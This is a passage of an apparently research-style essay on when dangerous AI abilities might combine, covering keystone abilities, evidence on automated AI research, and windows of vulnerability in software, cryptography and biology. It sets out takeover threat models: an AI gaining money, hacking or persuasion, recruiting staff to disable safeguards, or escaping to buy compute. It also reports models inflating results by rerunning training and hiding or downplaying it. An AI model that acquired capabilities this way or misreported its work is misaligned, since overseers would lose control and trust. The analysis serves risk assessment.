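Gainor's history includes less successful projects from the same years as Atlas. Navaho was to be a winged intercontinental missile with a rocket first stage and a second stage powered by two jet engines. The air force cancelled it in 1958 before it entered service, although Atlas used some of its rocket technology. Snark, another winged missile, lasted only from 1959 to 1961. A fair test would start with every promising set of parts and count how many became decisive weapons.

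AI Impacts' search for sudden progress comes a little closer to such a test because it covers many technologies. The jumps it documented of more than ten years' progress include high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes. Of all these jumps, AI Impacts considers only nuclear weapons arguably very important.

Rivals could also anticipate many of these combinations, and some reacted quickly. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made older battleships look obsolete, but Germany had partly offset the advantage by 1910. The French army, by contrast, failed to adapt even though the German campaign in Poland in 1939 had demonstrated the new way of fighting months before the attack on France.

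Predicting when a combination would be ready was harder than imagining it. American officers had the idea of a nuclear missile in 1945. In late 1953 Bruno Augenstein, a physicist at the RAND research institute, concluded that the United States could have one before 1960, five years sooner than the existing plan projected. The plan was only a few years old, and experts had misjudged the date even though they knew exactly which parts were missing.

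In the German case and, if Krepinevich is right, in precision strike, the last part to arrive was organisational rather than technical. The clearest example of a late technical part that made a weapon practical is therefore the light thermonuclear warhead. Even there, bombers had already brought much of the danger, and the Soviet Union built a missile without a light warhead. The cases are good evidence that important parts can mature many years apart, but weak evidence that the last technical part usually brings a sudden change.

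### Differences between weapons and AI

Software can spread much faster than weapons. The United States took five years to go from approving the Atlas missile to deploying it, and had to build each one separately. An AI company can copy a finished model onto thousands of computers almost immediately.

AI Impacts argues that easy copying does not cause a jump by itself. Almost all software is easy to copy, and a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one that already runs on just as many machines. But AI Impacts accepts that copying may amplify a jump that has another cause. If a new model has the last ability in a catastrophic combination, one that its predecessor lacked, every copy of the new model will have it too. The time between the first working example and a large force could then shrink from years to days, if enough computers are available.

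Armies also took years to reorganise because they had to retrain people and persuade officers to give up familiar methods. Copies of an AI system start with the same training, so they might adopt a new way of working together much faster. A criminal group or government using AI would still have to change its own habits. Military history is therefore a better guide to delays in human misuse than to delays in an AI takeover.

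The parts of a weapon improve more independently than AI abilities do. A better tank engine doesn't improve the radio, but training a new model can improve its hacking, planning and scientific knowledge at once. Waits of nine or twenty years should therefore be less common in AI. For example, OpenAI's first High ratings in biology, hacking and AI research all fell within sixteen months.

Engineers could also test a complete missile without starting a war. Walter Dornberger, who had led the V-2 programme, predicted in 1948 that a missile would need 500 test launches before it was ready for use. He overestimated the number, and the military could fire unarmed missiles until they worked. Researchers have no equivalent way to test whether an AI system would attempt a takeover when it could really succeed.

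## Abilities that let a system acquire the others

A keystone capability is an ability that lets an AI system acquire, build or buy the abilities it lacks. For example, a system that is good at AI research could help train a successor that is better at hacking, and one that can earn money could pay people to do what it cannot do itself. If a keystone capability arrives early, the other abilities could follow much sooner than expected from their own trends. The parts of a weapon, by contrast, cannot make one another. A rocket cannot help design its warhead, so the American missile programme had to wait until physicists could make one light enough.

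### A definition and an example

Whether an ability is a keystone depends on what the system can already do, on the catastrophe in question, and on which abilities lead to which others. Let *S* be the set of abilities the system has and *C* the catastrophic combination. A list of rules states which abilities are enough to acquire which others. To find everything within the system's reach, start with *S*, add every ability that the rules yield, apply the rules again to the larger set, and continue until nothing new appears. Call the result *R*(*S*). An ability *k* is a keystone if:

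- *R*(*S*) lacks at least one member of *C*, so the catastrophe is out of reach without *k*;
- *R*(*S* ∪ {*k*}) contains every member of *C*, so adding *k* brings the catastrophe within reach;
- *S* ∪ {*k*} does not yet contain every member of *C*, so the rules still have work to do.

The last condition excludes an ability that completes the combination simply by being the only one missing.

Take a system that can write software and do nothing else of interest. The rules below, and the times they take, are invented.

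| To acquire | The system needs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Research automation | 6 months |
| Persuasion | Research automation | 12 months |
| Money | Software skills and persuasion | 3 months |
| Human labour | Money | 1 month |
| Robotic laboratory skill | Research automation and human labour | 5 years |

At the start no rule applies, so the system can't acquire any new abilities. If it gains research automation, it acquires hacking after 6 months, persuasion after 12, money after 15 and human labour after 16. A catastrophe that requires hacking, persuasion and human labour then becomes possible, so research automation is a keystone for that catastrophe.

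Robotic laboratory skill would take more than six years to acquire. For a catastrophe that requires this skill, research automation is a keystone only if nobody intervenes during that time. Any practical use of the definition therefore needs a deadline. With a two-year deadline, research automation would not be a keystone for this catastrophe, because the system could not acquire the laboratory skill in time.

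Money is not a keystone in this example, because a system can use it to buy labour but not hacking or persuasion. It would become a keystone if criminals sold both as services. The rules depend on the world as well as the system, so people can sometimes remove a rule without changing the AI. For example, a bank that checks who is opening an account makes it harder for a system to use persuasion to get money.

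Real rules sometimes fail too, so a long route, such as the one from research automation to human labour, is less reliable than any single step in it.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He listed six tasks at which an AI system might excel and called great skill at any of them a superpower.

| Superpower | What it covers | What it could bring |
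|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI research and other ways of improving minds | A more intelligent system |
| Strategising | Planning and forecasting towards distant goals | Success against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Human helpers, or release from confinement |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in software | Computing power, money and control of infrastructure |
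| Technology research | Designing new technologies | Weapons and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people pay for | Money to buy influence, services and hardware |

Bostrom argued that a system with the first superpower could use it to gain any of the other five it lacked. He also thought other routes were possible. A system superb at strategy, for example, might arrange for human programmers to concentrate on making it more intelligent. Readers of the book have suggested other routes, such as persuading AI researchers to help or stealing money to hire them.

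Bostrom's superpowers are extreme levels of skill. If each led to all the others, it would hardly matter which came first. The links between present-day abilities are likely to be fewer and less reliable. A system that can persuade anyone of anything could recruit a research team, but one that shifts survey answers by 15 points probably could not.

### Four candidates

AI research can lead to more new abilities than any other digital skill, because developers already create most new AI abilities through training. It can also speed up further AI research. Its main requirement is computing power. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. An escaped system spending at that rate would need more than $8 million a year, before paying for any large training run. A system inside an AI company would already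 have the chips around it.

Learning on the job would help a model acquire skills that research automation may reach only slowly. Current language models cannot do this permanently, but a model that could would pick up a skill by practising, and its developer could then copy the skill to every other instance. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the regular work of their own research group, such as graphic design and planning projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 65% against the standards the group applies to its staff. The score measures how well models do real work when they start, but not whether they would be any better at it a month later.

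Earning money is the most general of the four abilities, since money can buy chips, equipment and the labour of people who have skills the system lacks. Buying an ability is also faster than learning it. But money does not reliably buy every ability. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained staff and still failed to produce a working biological weapon. Sellers of dangerous goods can also refuse the sale or report the buyer.

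Persuasion gives a system access to what other people have, which might include money, laboratory training or the authority to switch off a safeguard. One well-placed employee could be more useful than a thousand hired strangers. The published experiments measured changes of opinion after a short conversation, which are weak evidence that a system could persuade someone to risk prison. Each person a system recruits could also expose it.

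Persuasion and money mostly let a system use other people's abilities, while research and learning could give it abilities of its own. A system can use other people's abilities sooner, but only as long as those people cooperate. AI research is the only one of these abilities that companies are openly trying to automate in full, and most of the evidence is about it.

### Research with a score to improve

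Automated researchers do very well when someone has already defined a numerical score for the problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave AI agents the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method recovered, where 1 means that the strong model does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and tried again. After a combined 800 hours of work, they reached 0.97 and did better than human researchers. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

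*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended this approach to ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents devised training methods and data that reduced all ten in small open models without making the models less capable. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models more than four times as large.

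The comparison with people is less one-sided than it looks from those figures. The human score comes from ideas proposed by 28 experienced researchers, whereas the agents could test and revise each idea many times. That is a real advantage of automation, but it reflects persistence as much as insight. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public benchmarks could already measure them, so someone had already done a difficult part of the research, deciding what to measure, before the agents began.

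Dangerous abilities that can be measured well, such as hacking, should be easy to improve in the same way. An agent that can raise a modest score on a deception benchmark could presumably raise scores on a hacking benchmark too, if someone let it.

### Research without one

Agents do much worse when they have to find the idea themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of specialised chip time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

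On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. It achieved 15% when compared at equal running times and without improvements that broke the spirit of the task. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol could see. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model it was training). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out entirely.

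The models had difficulty even when they knew the idea. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. No model matched the original paper's score, even one that was given the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. The test covers a single invention, so it is weak evidence of how often agents would succeed across a whole field.

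*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers. An agent had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer each question, and the paper's authors graded the result. In both cases the agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected what they produced. Two papers are a small sample, and an author may be a harsh judge of someone else's answer to the same question. Still, both times the agents could build and run the experiments but could not turn them into research that an expert would accept.

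Models may be even worse at choosing what to work on. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the model may have done little better than guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test on newer models in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

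That result seems to conflict with the expectation that research judgement will rise along with other abilities. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement in the same month. Either the test measures something other than good judgement, such as the tastes of a few experts, or judgement has improved much more slowly than engineering.

Companies might automate their research even if their AI agents have weak judgement. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents could produce convincing but badly wrong evidence that a dangerous AI is safe, even if none of them tries to sabotage the work. The inflated write-ups in Epoch AI's test are a small example of how this might begin. If a company relied on such agents, its AI systems could gain dangerous new abilities at full speed while its safety research only appeared to keep up.

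### What the companies report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set a year earlier. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its staff still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to train larger systems. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

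OpenAI published more detailed figures in November. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but they failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. A computer can usually check whether such code works, so ease of checking evidently does not explain every gap in ability within AI research.

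Agents are also much less dependable than the first figure implies. The benchmark-based forecast that Naam criticises said that AI could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability on 1 September, but his ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. So an agent might finish nearly half of the afternoon-length tasks it gets and still need checking on anything longer than about ten minutes. That is very useful to a researcher who can spot a bad answer, but much less useful to a system trying to improve itself without help. Naam's critics reply that some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies.

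Anthropic's record is the strongest evidence of a speed-up. METR staff spent eleven weeks on their assessment of the company and interviewed around fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that capabilities were advancing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, capabilities would have advanced at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

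The figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their actual ability, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. But METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year.

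Mowshowitz notes that the result surprised METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

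Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress as of October, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

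Both statements could be true. Progress gets harder as easy improvements run out, so AI may be keeping up a pace that would otherwise have slowed. The situation may also have changed in the seven weeks between the statements. But the October statement deserves more weight until Google publishes something newer, because it rests on measurements and the November one rests on an executive's remark. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists Google's thresholds for both accelerating and automating AI research as not reached. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated a roughly 31% chance that Google will report crossing one of them by the end of 2027.

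These companies have only a partial keystone, because AI helps its developers build the next set of abilities sooner but people still supply the judgement. AI can therefore speed up the development of other dangerous abilities years before a system could acquire them by itself. This can happen without any bad intentions from the AI. A company that uses agents to make its models better at programming will probably make them better at hacking too.

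### Whether a keystone closes the gaps

In many forecasts, uneven abilities stop mattering once AI research is fully automated, because the automated researchers would fix whatever was still missing. The philosopher William MacAskill estimates that automation could produce three to five years of AI progress in a single year. If progress on every ability sped up by that much, a four-year gap between the first and last would shrink to between 10 and 16 months. That would leave far less time to prepare, but still more than if all five abilities arrived within a few weeks.

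It is less clear whether every ability would speed up equally. Epoch AI divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates how far current systems automate each task on a scale from 0 to 5. More and faster agents can do the thinking and programming sooner, but the research also involves waiting for a training run to finish, for a volunteer to come back a month later, or for cells to grow.

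Suppose that an ability is *T* months away without automation, and that automation makes a share *s* of the remaining work *k* times faster without affecting the rest. If the steps have to happen one after another, the ability will now arrive after

*T* × (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole program. The table applies it to three abilities, using invented dates and assuming that research agents make their share of the work ten times faster. In the last column, the agents speed up 95% of the work on hacking, 60% on persuasion and 20% on laboratory skill.

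| Ability | No automation | 95% of the work speeds up for all three | Unequal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 24 months | 3½ months | 3½ months |
| Persuasion | 36 months | 5 months | 16½ months |
| Laboratory skill | 72 months | 10½ months | 59 months |
| Gap between first and last | 48 months | 7 months | 55½ months |

With equal shares, automation nearly closes the gap between the arrival of hacking and laboratory skill. With unequal shares, every ability still arrives earlier, but the gap grows by 7 months, because hacking arrives 20 months earlier and laboratory skill only 13. A keystone ability could therefore make dangerous abilities arrive further apart.

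How research gets its feedback determines which column is closer to reality. The experiments with automated researchers favour the unequal column, since the agents did best where a program could score each attempt within hours. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Researchers at Google DeepMind, in *Conjecture Machines* (2026), expect checking AI-generated ideas to become the new bottleneck in science. If agents propose a hundred times as many experiments but laboratories can run only twice as many, most of the extra ideas will wait to be tested.

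Limited computing power could slow even purely digital research. A thousand automated researchers sharing the chips that a hundred people used cannot each run as many experiments as those people did. They could choose their experiments more carefully, but models currently lack the judgement to do this. METR found no obvious bottleneck, which counts against this worry for the next year at Anthropic, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

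By November 2026, hacking had reached OpenAI's highest level without full research automation. Most of the abilities that AI systems still lack, such as designing new weapons or doing laboratory work without human help, are ones where feedback is slow or expensive. Research automation would therefore have the least effect on several of the abilities furthest behind.

Automated researchers might get around this by changing how systems learn. Better simulations could replace some laboratory work, and a model that learned from a few examples, as people do, would need fewer experiments. In the table, making the agents a hundred times faster instead of ten would make laboratory skill arrive only about a month sooner. Speeding up 80% of the work instead of 20% would make it arrive more than three years sooner, at 20 months. A single discovery about learning could therefore matter more than much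 faster agents, but nobody knows whether automated researchers would make one quickly.

A system may also be able to do without the ability that is slow to arrive. In the worked example, it can hire people after 16 months, five years before robots could do the laboratory work. If hired people are a good enough substitute, a lag in physical skill, however long, does not delay the catastrophe. But the system has to wait for the robots if those people are unwilling, unskilled or too likely to tell others.

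## When attack capabilities arrive before defences

The harm that a new ability can do depends partly on what defenders have ready when it arrives. The window of vulnerability is the time between an attack becoming available and an adequate defence being in place:

*W* = date of adequate defence − date of attack

If criminals can carry out an attack from 1 March and defenders are ready on 1 June, the window is three months. The window is negative if the defence came first. How much protection is adequate depends on the harm. Protecting 95% of home computers might keep a virus from spreading widely, but protecting 95% of power stations would still leave some for an attacker to shut down.

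### Finding, fixing and installing

To defend software, someone has to find the weakness, someone has to write a fix, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. AI can help a great deal with finding weaknesses, because a model can read the code and test whether a suspected flaw is real. It can also write a fix and check that the program still runs. Installation depends much more on people. The owner of a machine has to know that it runs the software, find a time to restart it, and check that the new version doesn't break anything, and some machines have nobody looking after them.

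Fixes can already be very quick. In April 2026 cPanel, which makes software for managing web servers, published a fix for all supported versions about 28 hours after confirming a flaw. Its full email to partners and customers went out almost a day after the fix.

Software makers can get fixes installed faster by installing them automatically. When WordPress, a popular system for building websites, repaired a critical flaw in July 2026, it turned on forced automatic updates, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). Wordfence, which sells security for WordPress sites, protected its paying customers against the attack the same day and scheduled that protection for free users 30 days later. A site that could not install the update might therefore wait an extra month for protection if its owner did not pay.

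An invented timeline shows why installation time matters. Attackers and defenders both start looking for a flaw on day 0. Without AI, defenders find it on day 120, then take 40 days to develop a repair and another 90 to install it everywhere. Attackers find the flaw on day 200. In the other cases, AI speeds up finding and repairing the flaw, but installation still takes 90 days unless the table gives another figure.

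| Case | Defenders find flaw | Repair ready | Installation complete | Attack available | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Day 120 | Day 160 | Day 250 | Day 200 | 50 days |
| Both sides ten times faster | Day 12 | Day 16 | Day 106 | Day 20 | 86 days |
| Both sides a hundred times faster | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 92 | Day 2 | 90 days |
| Ten times faster, installation in 30 days | Day 12 | Day 16 | Day 46 | Day 20 | 26 days |
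| Ten times faster, but attackers get AI 60 days late | Day 12 | Day 16 | Day 106 | Day 74 | 32 days |

When both sides work ten times faster, the defence is complete 144 days sooner, but the attack arrives 180 days sooner, so the window grows. As AI gets faster still, the window approaches the installation time, whichever side started ahead. Making repairs instantaneous would then save only four days. Giving defenders a 60-day head start helps nearly as much as installing repairs three times faster, and a 96-day head start would close the window.

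The head start is less useful if defenders have to publish the repair, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. If attackers could find the flaw within a day of the repair's release on day 16, the window would be 89 days and the head start would achieve nothing. For this reason, software makers sometimes give a repair to the largest operators in secret before publishing it.

### More effort on both sides

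AI lets attackers and defenders search much more software for the same money. In the model of software in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), when both sides invest more, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later.

The model concerns a system with *N* undiscovered flaws. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average, until none are left. The attacker puts in effort *A* and the defender puts in *D*, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If the two sides search independently and neither effort exceeds *N*, the expected number of flaws the attacker can use is

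*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

The table applies this to a system with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides. The last column also assumes that defenders install repairs for only half the flaws they find, an assumption Garfinkel and Dafoe do not make.

| Effort on each side | Usable flaws if defenders repair everything they find | Usable flaws if they install half the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
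| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

When attacker and defender both put in little effort, they mostly find different flaws, so the attacker knows of some that the defender has missed. When both put in a lot, the defender finds nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in land invasions, where defenders can fill the gaps in their line once armies are large enough. They doubt that it holds for a warship defending against missiles, because its interceptors would probably get in each other's way before they could cover every path to the ship. More investment eventually favours the defender only if the defender can cover every route.

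The model treats a flaw as closed as soon as a defender finds it, so it leaves out the window of vulnerability before the repair is installed. If half the repairs never reach the machines that need them, more searching by both sides keeps helping the attacker instead of eventually favouring the defender.

The assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently probably also makes the model too pessimistic. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, leaving fewer that only the attacker knows about. Garfinkel and Dafoe raised this possibility and called the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous. They thought defenders would clearly win in the long run only by finding most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

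### The adaptation buffer

Defenders sometimes get a head start. Developers usually keep their best models on their own computers, where they can refuse requests and ban users. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone can use these models on their own computer without such controls. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

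The buffer ends because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. Toner observes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. She argues against trying to keep dangerous models away from criminals indefinitely, because that would require watching more and more people as the computers they need get smaller. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that controlling which systems people build and spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and calls for societies to reduce the harm that a capability does once it has spread.

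If preparation takes time *P* from the capability's first appearance, and the buffer lasts for time *L*, the window is *P* − *L*. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best public models. OpenAI judged in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for hacking, so if the lag is six months, anyone might be able to run a comparable model from about March 2027. A water company that needs two years to replace its weakest systems would then have a window of 18 months.

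Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of new capabilities, and researchers by forecasting them better, so that preparation starts before the first model has the ability. She thought the buffer had begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's tests of its deep research system, released in February 2025. With a lag of only months, that buffer has probably ended. It is less clear how much danger this has created, because the laboratory trial with novices found no significant benefit from models released later that year.

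She acknowledges that the strategy might fail. Several dangers might arrive together, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without a new model. She is also less hopeful that adaptation would work against an AI takeover, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

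### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, published fixes for two critical flaws that could let an outsider run commands on a web server. The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the work on the language, describes how the fixes came about in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

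| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the first signs of a problem |
| 30 July 2026 | The security company Calif begins an AI-assisted audit |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the problem |
| 17 October | Amazon records the first known attempts to exploit it |
| 20 October | Word leaks, two days before the planned release |
| 21 October | The maintainers publish the repairs |
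| 19 November | They publish more repairs, including one for an incomplete October fix |

Calif needed 12 days to show the problem was serious, and the repair took another 71 days, even though several people worked on it full time. The maintainers had tried to fix it before, but every solution they considered had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many independently written extensions. They also made decisions by consensus and had no proof that anyone could exploit the flaw, so the work kept stalling. The PHP Foundation called that earlier delay a structural failure. Writing code faster would have done little to solve these problems.

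*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that the plan was to get the fixes to the biggest hosting companies before the public release. When word leaked, European and British cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). Anyone can disconnect a server without a fix, but its users then lose access to it.

Operators were slow to start installing the patched version. On the day of release, they had to work out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell that it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) noted that many servers ran outdated versions. Nine days after the release, Whittaker wrote that much of the internet was still vulnerable.

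The disaster many people expected did not happen. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported on 22 October that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. A day later, Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, reported that, according to experts, most of the published attack methods worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

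By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Three days later the security company GreyNoise had counted at least six successful attacks, and another company alleged that Chinese hackers had breached servers affiliated with the US government (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*).

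The length of the window depends on which events one counts. The first known attempts came four days before the repair. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that one of the October repairs was incomplete. Even a site that installed every update immediately was therefore not fully protected until 19 November, 33 days after the first known attempts, and servers that nobody has updated are still exposed.

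Whittaker credits the limited damage to the secrecy beforehand and to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Irei (2026) later asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The low number of break-ins is not enough to tell, because the precautions may have prevented others.

### Early access for defenders

AI developers began giving PHP's defenders access to strong models before the emergency. Earlier in 2026 the PHP Foundation had scanned the language with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. It later added an OpenAI tool for checking reported flaws and got PHP into an OpenAI programme that paid for Calif's audit. The reports of 11 August, rather than the Mythos scan, made the old problem a priority. The best result of the help was therefore to prove a two-year-old suspicion while the details were still secret.

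It is less clear that early access gave defenders an advantage over attackers. Constantin reports that Calif used only generally available models and thought its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model. A skilled attacker could have used similar tools. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found the flaws and reported further ways to exploit them on 24 August. Three groups therefore found the same problem within two weeks.

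That overlap supports Garfinkel and Dafoe's suggestion that AI tools will lead people to the same flaws. This helps defenders once they have installed a repair, because the repair also blocks an attacker who found the same flaw. But it makes a long delay in producing the repair more dangerous. During the ten weeks it took to produce the PHP repair, anyone with similar tools and enough skill might have found the flaw too. Whittaker notes that the people behind the first attacks may have discovered it themselves or stolen the details.

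Better tools for finding flaws create more work for the people who repair them. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors who try to reproduce every report before reaching a verdict. AI helps them sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every repair.

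OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber programme for defenders with few resources. That should help them find and check flaws, but maintainers who lack time to repair known flaws may need more people to help them more than they need another model. The PHP Foundation added two people to its security work between July and September, and the security team began moving from consensus towards majority decisions.

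### Cryptography

With encryption, a window can open years before an attack is possible, because someone can record secret messages today and read them once the attack exists. Suppose an organisation needs five years to switch to stronger encryption, its messages must stay secret for ten years, and an attack on the old encryption arrives in year 12. The organisation finishes switching seven years before the attack, but an attacker who recorded its messages between years 2 and 5 can read them in year 12, when they must still be secret. The window therefore opens in year 2 and lasts three years.

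A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today, so governments and companies are moving to post-quantum systems designed to resist one. Several of these systems rely on certain mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, presenting results found by one of its internal models. One paper describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

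A panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break the main US post-quantum standards. But the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) predicts that the attack will improve, and advises organisations to keep moving to post-quantum systems. An organisation that waited for certainty would keep using encryption known to be vulnerable to quantum computers, and attackers could record more of its messages to decrypt later.

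Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses in cryptography now in use and told the US government without publishing the details. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that the companies had restricted access to the findings. This may create an adaptation buffer, but outsiders don't know how long it will last. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but warns against assuming that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

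### Biology

A vaccine takes much longer to deliver than a software update because it needs trials on volunteers, factories to make it, and people to distribute and inject it. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, so an AI that could design the same vaccine instantly would have saved only two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, about eleven months later, and most people waited longer for a dose.

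The software model also fits biology poorly. A program has a limited number of flaws, and once defenders repair one, attackers can no longer use it. Knowing that a pathogen is dangerous does not protect anyone from it, and defenders could not prepare a separate vaccine against every pathogen that someone might design. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

Some defences against biological attacks work before anyone knows what the threat is. Toner's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing drugs that work against many viruses. A filtering mask, for instance, can protect against a new pathogen as well as an old one. If governments put such measures in place early enough, defences could be ready before the attack capability arrives. Attackers also have to do slow physical work, which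 gives defenders more time than they would have against a hacking tool that anyone can copy.

### Whether defensive uses can wait

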